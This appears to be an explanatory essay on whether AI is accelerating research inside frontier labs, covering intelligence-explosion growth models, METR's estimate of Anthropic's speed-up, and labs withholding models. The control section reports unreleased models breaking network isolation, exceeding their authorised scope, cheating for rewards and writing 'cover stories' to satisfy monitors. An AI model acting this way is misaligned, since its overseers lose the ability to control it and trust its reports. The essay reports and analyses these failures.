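If λ/β is above 1, each doubling of the software takes less time than the one before, so AI progress keeps accelerating without new chips. This would be a software intelligence explosion. If λ/β is below 1, each doubling takes longer, even though AI does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore point out that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion isn't guaranteed, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly.

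Davidson and Houlden add chips for experiments as a second ingredient of research. Research input becomes labour^α × chips^(1−α), and the ratio that matters becomes

*r* = λα/β.

Their middle values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give *r* = 1.2. With λ and β unchanged, *r* would be 2.4 if experiments needed no chips, because α would then be 1. If α were below about 0.42, *r* would be below 1 and progress would slow down.

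The initial jump in speed affects the gap more than *r* does, at least at first. Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They assume that software has accounted for half of recent AI progress and chips for the other half. If the stock of chips stops growing, making software progress eight times as fast would therefore make overall AI progress four times as fast. With a three-month lag, the gap would jump from 3.75 points to 15. By contrast, with *r* at 1.2, each further doubling of software would take only about 3% less time than the one before.

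### How large are the returns?

The ratio *r* has a simple interpretation that makes it possible to estimate from history: when the total amount of research ever done in a field doubles, how many times does the software double? Epoch AI's figure for computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images, is about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden start from it and make five adjustments:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models.
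- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining.
- They lower it to 3, because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer grow.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick the easy gains that appear each time the hardware gets bigger.
- They lower it to 1.2, because returns probably worsen as a field matures.

Each adjustment is reasonable, but their sizes are partly guesswork, and the result depends on them. Without the first adjustment, the result would be below 1.

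*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates and adds a new one. The published estimates include those by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess and by Ho and Whitfill for language models and computer vision. The range of 1 to 4 comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

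| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
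| Eth and Davidson | Growth of software efficiency compared with growth of research | None | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so this evidence can't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down after full automation. Measuring research input differently is enough to move Tadepalli's central estimate from above 1 to below it. That estimate, about 1.07, is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year in logarithms) divided by the growth rate of research input (0.86), which is based on the number of staff at frontier labs. Cunningham and colleagues also count chips as a research input and assume that total input has tripled each year, a growth rate of about 1.10. With that figure, Tadepalli's estimate falls to 0.84.

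Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's tools are already good enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They assume the returns to research are 1 and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those points must make researchers productive enough to double efficiency again in less time, which requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

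Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. They base this on the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. At 15% a point, 16 points would have made the staff more than nine times as productive. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. They also think the value is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

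These results are compatible because Davidson and Houlden's estimates of *r* apply to a lab that has automated all its research, while the 9% applies to one that hasn't. They also estimate a chance of about 60% that, after full automation, software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress at least ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Still, if their estimates are roughly right, the last row of the gap table describes an unlikely but not remote outcome of full automation.

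### Experiments need chips

AI can supply more researchers, but it can't quickly supply more chips to test their ideas on. This could be a severe limit, because experiments use most of a lab's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models, and the rest went to experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is high, clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments. When it is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so if experiments are the limit, more thinking alone doesn't produce more progress.

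Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, the two substitute well for each other, so a shortage of chips needn't stop an intelligence explosion. The other version accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing power as models grow, and its estimate of the elasticity is close to zero. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

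There are three replies to the pessimistic version:

- Better algorithms have made experiments cheaper in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could test more and more ideas, as Eth and Davidson argue.
- Growth in chips hasn't let labs run more experiments at full scale, according to Davidson and Houlden, because the models have grown too. Software has improved anyway.
- Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by only 40%. If chips were the only limit, they would have expected to work at a tenth of the speed.

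The first reply is weaker if new algorithms help mainly at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would keep inventing better algorithms that it couldn't use. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large scales because they expected to have more chips, and they might find other kinds if they didn't. The people interviewed were only guessing, and they hadn't tried working with a tenth of the chips.

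If a shortage of chips for experiments tightly limits progress, *m* stays low and the internal-public gap stays close to what the release lag alone would produce. But that wouldn't help outsiders with few chips keep up. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, with λ at 0.6, a group with the same software as the lab but a hundredth of its chips, both for running copies and for experiments, progresses at about a sixteenth of the lab's speed. The figure is the same whether or not labour can replace experiments, because the group has a hundredth of both.

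### Training runs take time

A lab may think of improvements quickly and still need months to train a model that uses them. If training always takes three months, the lab can't complete more than four successive rounds of improvement and training a year.

The usual reply is that a lab can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. Davidson and Houlden tested this in a variant of their model where training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Each halving requires one extra doubling of software. This changed the probabilities by at most two percentage points, partly because the rule also makes slowdowns gentler, since training can take longer again when progress slows.

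Long training runs can also make the gap rise and fall. Nobody can use a model that is still in training, so the best internal model improves in steps. Suppose a lab progresses at 30 points a year and finishes a new model every three months, each 7.5 points better than the last. If it releases each model after one month, the gap is 7.5 points for that month and then zero for two months, so comparing the internal and public models on a single day could show a large gap or none. The average gap is 2.5 points, which matches *m* × *g* × *L*. If the lab waits three months to release each model, the gap is always 7.5 points.

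### Ideas get harder to find

AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains and can't make them again. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues add that AI will probably help more with some parts of the work than others, which could produce "growth spurts" that run out. If the code that runs on a lab's chips is 50% efficient, for example, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Likewise, if training consists of two steps that cost the same and AI makes one free, the total cost falls only by half. Further progress then depends on the step that AI can't improve.

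The equation already includes diminishing returns through β, so their existence doesn't rule out an explosion. Whether extra AI research outweighs them depends on *r*. Davidson and Houlden also assume that software can improve only up to a ceiling. They put it 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first fully automated system, partly by guessing how much more efficient learning could be than it is in people, and call this a massive uncertainty. In their median case, progress speeds up at first but slows down well before it reaches the ceiling.

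Suppose returns are poor, at the lowest value considered (*r* = 0.4), and automation first makes software progress eight times as fast, so that software doubles in about 11 days instead of three months. Each doubling then takes 37% longer than the one before. The pace returns to normal after roughly seven months, by which time the software has doubled nearly seven times instead of two or three.

The gap between internal and public capabilities would grow during those months, then shrink back as later releases passed the lab's progress on to customers. A rival that had only the old tools throughout would still be about four doublings behind, and the model includes no way for it to catch up. Even a temporary burst of progress could therefore give one lab a lasting lead over rivals that missed it.

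### Some tasks resist automation

When machines speed up part of a job, the rest takes up a larger share of the total time. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it could stop progress from accelerating no matter how many agents a lab runs.

The basic growth model misses this because it measures all research in the same units. Tadepalli points out that the model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In this version, research accelerates lastingly only if AI becomes cheaper to run on the tasks it can do and the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

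The share left to people sets a ceiling on research, even with unlimited AI labour. If σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another, research can be at most

(share left to people)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could do alone. With Tadepalli's main value of σ, 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times if people must still do half the tasks and about 370 times if they must do a tenth. If tasks can't make up for each other at all, σ is zero and the ceilings are only 2 and 10.

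To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Judging by the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That would be fast enough for an explosion in 85% of the simulations. Both requirements hold in 49% of the simulations, and in 80% the AI's efficiency is a tighter constraint than the tasks it can't do. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and are based on past data. The model also leaves out limits on experiments and training compute.

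That last result is less reassuring than it seems because it treats a task's length as its difficulty. An experienced scientist may need only ten minutes to choose between two research projects, yet that choice may be beyond a model that can write software for a week. METR found this kind of unevenness in the labs' internal agents. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D* says that labs don't yet know how to train research taste.

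The essay argues, however, that labs can speed up a great deal without automating research taste. If agents write the code, watch the experiments and spot odd results, scientists can try more ideas and learn sooner whether each one works. That supports a moderate value of *m* but not an explosion. Toner and colleagues found that experts who disagreed about a plateau also made different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not resolve their disagreement.

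If only some kinds of work speed up, the gap will be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration is more likely in "narrow" capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in the broader ones that most of the economy needs. An internal model could then be far ahead of the public one at research but barely ahead at running a business. An index that averages many tests would understate the lead in research, which matters most for building the next model.

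Labs may add to this unevenness by neglecting other work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D* guesses that for a year or two, public models will perform well below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because the labs' best people will be busy improving the skills that speed up the labs' own work. Teachers and novelists would notice little change during that time, then abrupt change once the labs turned to those jobs.

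## Is AI already speeding up research inside the labs?

How fast the gap grows depends largely on *m*, a lab's acceleration. METR's November study of Anthropic gives the most detailed estimate of *m*. It found that the company's pace had doubled relative to the period between March 2024 and October 2025, which METR thought was probably due mainly to AI. Most of the labs' own figures also indicate a speedup, but agents' results on real research work are less impressive than their benchmark scores.

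### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. They interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, headcounts, records of who had contributed to which advance, counts of code written, spending on agents, and surveys in which each team rated how much AI helped. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

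METR had not expected a large acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growth in computing power. It thought a lab could speed up markedly only if some other input to research grew remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

The main measurement comes from METR, which plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to METR's report as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

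METR's overall judgement is slightly different, at about twice the earlier rate, and the team would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It makes sense that this range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the scatter of the scores and not the chance that the index measures the wrong thing. Most of those who worked on the project supported the estimate of two, but some disagreed.

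The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Across METR's alternative analyses, it ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

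A related explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts the more dramatic forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from starting behind the frontier. If so, some of that acceleration was a one-time effect. It would still have widened the gap between Anthropic's staff and its customers, but it would be weaker evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

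### What outsiders would have measured

According to Infobae, the earlier estimate of 1.7 came from Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 and was made without the company's newest internal models. The difference from METR's 1.9 is small compared with the margin of error, but there is a reason to expect estimates based on released models to understate the trend.

Released models show where a lab was some months ago. Suppose a lab progresses at 15 points a year until October 2025 and 30 points a year after that, and always releases its models after three months. By October 2026, insiders have seen a full year of progress at the new pace, or 30 points. In that year, the public has seen three months at the old pace and nine at the new one, or about 26 points. An outsider would conclude that progress had sped up 1.75 times, when it had doubled. The error disappears if the new pace holds steady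 for long enough. If the lab keeps accelerating, or holds its models back for longer, outsiders will keep underestimating the speedup.

Because so few models were released after the change, outsiders could also mistake a change of pace for a single lucky model. By Anthropic's calculation, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the earlier trend line, but Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it, within the margin of error. thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could have argued for one jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change. In the spring, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considered several such explanations (Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Mythos Preview might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have made a one-time gain early by training an unusually large model. Its price was about five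 times as high, which suggested a model about five times as large. The scores of Models 2, 3 and 4, which the public didn't have, make both explanations harder to defend.

### Is AI the cause?

A faster rise in scores doesn't show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic was already using more computing power every year before October 2025, and that growth did not speed up enough to explain the change.

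METR also considered causes other than AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, Rodriguez says that hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026.

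Part of that argument works by elimination, so it depends on having considered all the plausible alternatives. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Epoch AI had also attributed the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models came from a new training method that a lab could have adopted without help from AI. They are a less convincing explanation for a change in late 2025, because OpenAI already had one in 2024, although labs have kept improving them.

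The 80% refers to the increase in Anthropic's pace, not to the share of the research that AI does. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, then on the simplest reading AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Without the added help from AI, the pace would be 1.2, so that help makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's estimate compares the present with an earlier period rather than with a present without AI, so a doubling by METR's measure can be consistent with less than a doubling by Anthropic's. METR still concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration under way at the time, KSL reported.

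METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within 12 months, including a shortage of data, of better algorithms, or of computing power for training and experiments. It found no clear obstacle, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic shared more detail.

### Twelve times as productive

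Anthropic's staff put the benefit of AI much higher in informal Slack polls. Those who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The tools made them about 20% slower, but the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is not informative about Anthropic in 2026, because those tools are long out of date and the programmers were not used to them. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust a poll.

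METR had objected to Anthropic's surveys before. In a May review of the company's February Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, question wording and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that this probably makes the measured benefit too small, since the people who gain most from AI stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who applied, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

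METR's next design avoids the problem by giving everyone an AI model and varying which model they get. In a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart.

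That is better evidence than a poll, because METR assigned the models at random and measured the result. But the pilot covered only one task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work that AI does best, and METR describes its research notes as unpolished. The pilot also didn't measure how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

### From a faster researcher to a faster lab

Even accurate figures for how much AI speeds up individual researchers would overstate how much it speeds up the lab as a whole, because AI helps with some kinds of research work more than others and doesn't give the lab more chips for experiments.

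Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked through both steps using a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Suppose that researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, that they now produce *M* times as much of it, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, the uplift for a researcher is

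*U* = *M*^β.

With β at one half, an eightfold increase in code (*M* = 8) makes the researcher only 2.83 times as productive, because reading, thinking and discussing results still take as long as before.

Kwa found that, given the eightfold increase in code, the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time to other work, so AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have spent nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up in coding is enough. The table shows some of Kwa's results, with the elasticity of substitution in the first column.

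| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The weaker assumption is that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same job. If the same is true of Anthropic's staff, the adjusted increase in code is about 4.4 times, and the uplift in a more cautious version of the model falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be coding more because it has become fun, or producing software that adds little to the research and that they wouldn't have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, and only Claude has checked the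 mathematics.

The second step goes from the researcher to the lab. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Greenblatt:

speed-up of the lab's research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes the lab 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the lab's speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Even if the staff were right about an uplift of 12, the lab would be only about 3.9 times as fast. The exponents are a guess, but the formula shows how the same company could have a poll result of 12 and a measured acceleration of about two.

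It also shows that the labs' earlier claims were stronger than they may have sounded. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 would be enough to double the lab's speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim literally to mean that the company would be equally happy to give up all AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. On that reading, a true fourfold uplift seemed very unlikely at the time.

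### How much of the work does AI lead?

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to measure how much research their models do, as opposed to how much faster the research goes.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning the model carries the work forward while people supervise. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model might overrate work done by another version of itself. Outsiders would need examples of the rated work to check whether this happened.

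Extrapolating from the trend, Todd, quoted by thezvi, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the trend covers only six months, starting from an index close to zero, and the first quarter of the work to be automated is presumably the easiest.

The index also can't be converted into a speed-up. If the 26% took no human time and the rest went at the old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with much of the rest, and supervising Claude takes time. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, not from work AI did entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

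In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced, based on its own measurements, that it had one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an automated research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

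OpenAI's published figures show that its researchers now use agents heavily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human labour, though as recently as June they had worked less than the people did.

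Those are measures of effort. The closest thing to a measure of output is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that researchers had also gained access to more computing power over that time, so the agents don't explain all of the increase.

OpenAI makes modest claims about how much AI speeds up its research. It found that agents contribute at every stage but seldom do high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, so "intern" is a fair description of the agents. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks. It says only that its tools are "meaningfully accelerating" the work.

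### Evidence from real work

The strongest challenge to claims of rapid acceleration also comes from OpenAI, which has published how often its agents succeed at real internal tasks of different lengths and updated the figures in November. Google released a similar chart for a single period. By Naam's reading of these charts, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for unclear instructions and broken tools.

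Naam calculates that estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. That is a good reason to be wary of extrapolations such as the 87-hour time horizon for Mythos Preview.

Some of the difference arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth of that time. This could explain a tenfold difference, but not a 33-fold or 41-fold one. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark, and much of a researcher's work can't be marked that way.

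Slow growth in this measure doesn't rule out an acceleration. Researchers hand over harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate for tasks of a given length could stay flat while the agents became much more useful. An agent can save work without succeeding 80% of the time, if a researcher can run four at once and quickly discard the failures. Naam's figures also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, which has not published comparable data.

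AI agents also fell short in a small test of whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. The test covered only two projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both had better models since, but the result fits METR's finding from early 2026 that internal agents were much better at building software than at strategic judgment.

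In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that today's tools fell short of a self-sustaining acceleration, which is another reason for caution. METR's later finding is consistent with that estimate, because a lab can double its pace when its tools improve and then stay at the new pace.

METR lists several ways its estimate could be wrong. The acceleration may not extend to messier work than the AECI covers. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and growth in the AECI has at times understated the growth in real-world effects. If AI takes over more research tasks, the pace could increase further.

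### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's over the year. In April, in the system card for Mythos Preview, the company said that its acceleration was "well short of" a lasting, AI-driven doubling and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgment. By September, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. It then gave the figure of 1.7 in the Haiku card. On 10 November it told investors that it had met its own safety threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models.

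When METR's report came out, Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". It does not appear to have done so by the end of November. Dario Amodei published an essay on 30 November, but it does not replace the promised analysis. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

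## Why would a lab keep its best model to itself?

A lab that speeds up its research can stop the internal-public gap from growing by releasing each model sooner. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI instead repeatedly held models back or gave them only to chosen customers. They mostly cited safety, saying that some models were dangerously good at hacking and that others did not stay within the limits their developers set. A shortage of chips and a wish to stay ahead of rivals may also have contributed, but the companies say less about those reasons.

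### Danger of misuse

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. In Anthropic's tests, it reproduced a flaw and wrote a demonstration attack on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The restricted release gave defenders a head start on attackers, who might otherwise have used the model to find such flaws before the software's owners had fixed them. Anthropic offered the participating companies up to $100 million in usage credits, Axios reported, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

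Anthropic's Logan Graham said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic's stated goal was to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, which it intended to try first on its weaker Opus models.

The list of recipients also makes it less likely that Anthropic was mainly hiding the model from competitors. Eleven of the companies joined Project Glasswing, a defensive security initiative, and they included Google and Microsoft, which both train their own models.

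OpenAI withheld only some of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Other customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. For customers who never make such requests, this kind of restriction leaves a much smaller capability gap than withholding the whole model.

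### Models that the labs can't control

Having a model refuse certain requests helps when the danger comes from the user, but not when the model itself goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2, to the public, so the decision did not stop its releases for long.

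OpenAI had also just had a control failure during its own research. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. OpenAI now requires its training environments for frontier models to be cut off from the internet. A training pause affects the gap differently from a withheld release because it also delays internal models.

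The broadest claim about control came on 24 November, when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

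Her sources described two problems. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning them by cheating, which can include bypassing safety rules. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But the newest internal models show less of it, and some have written a "cover story" that satisfies the people or programs monitoring them.

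People at both companies were therefore debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted training to stop. unwire.hk notes that neither company had made a decision.

With that many sources, the debate is very probably real. The article gives no numbers on how widely staff share the fears or how badly the models behaved, so both are harder to judge. The companies' official replies were more limited. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's IPO prospectus also discloses a similar delay, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

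Sceptics suspect a commercial motive. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reports the accusation that safety scares help protect the industry from competitors, at a time when both labs want rivals to accept shared limits. That motive could explain why an executive would talk up the danger, but it doesn't explain well why employees told Mills they feared their own executives would choose profits over safety.

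If the problem is controlling the model, withholding it from the public solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," since the lab's own staff would still be using it.

### Requests from the government

In mid-2026, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman told staff that the US government had requested this limit, according to two unnamed people who spoke to The Information. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later.

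Altman reportedly saw this as the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. OpenAI thus accepted the requested delay, presumably to avoid a longer one. The delay reportedly applied to customers and not to OpenAI's own use of the model. A government that slows releases without slowing internal use widens the gap, even if it has good security reasons.

### Protecting a research lead

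A released model gives rivals a better tool and lets them learn from its outputs, for example by distillation. A lab could avoid both by keeping the model in house. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave this reason for any of the restrictions described above.

In the documented cases of this competitive motive, labs withheld information rather than models. OpenAI cited competition when it withheld the details of how it made GPT-4, and Anthropic cut evidence from METR's report partly because it might show other developers how to go faster.

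Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company would also have a motive to withhold models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to sell its best research tool to those rivals.

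The decision not to sell Model 2 would fit this explanation, though it would also fit Anthropic's own description of the model as exploratory.

### Chips for customers or chips for research

A chip serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company says customers want more than it can supply. Even paying users have run into message caps and slower service at peak hours, Tom's Hardware reported separately.

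The table shows how the two labs have divided their spending on computing power.

| Lab and period | Total | Customers, including free users | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | At most 49% | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | At most 34% | At least 66% |

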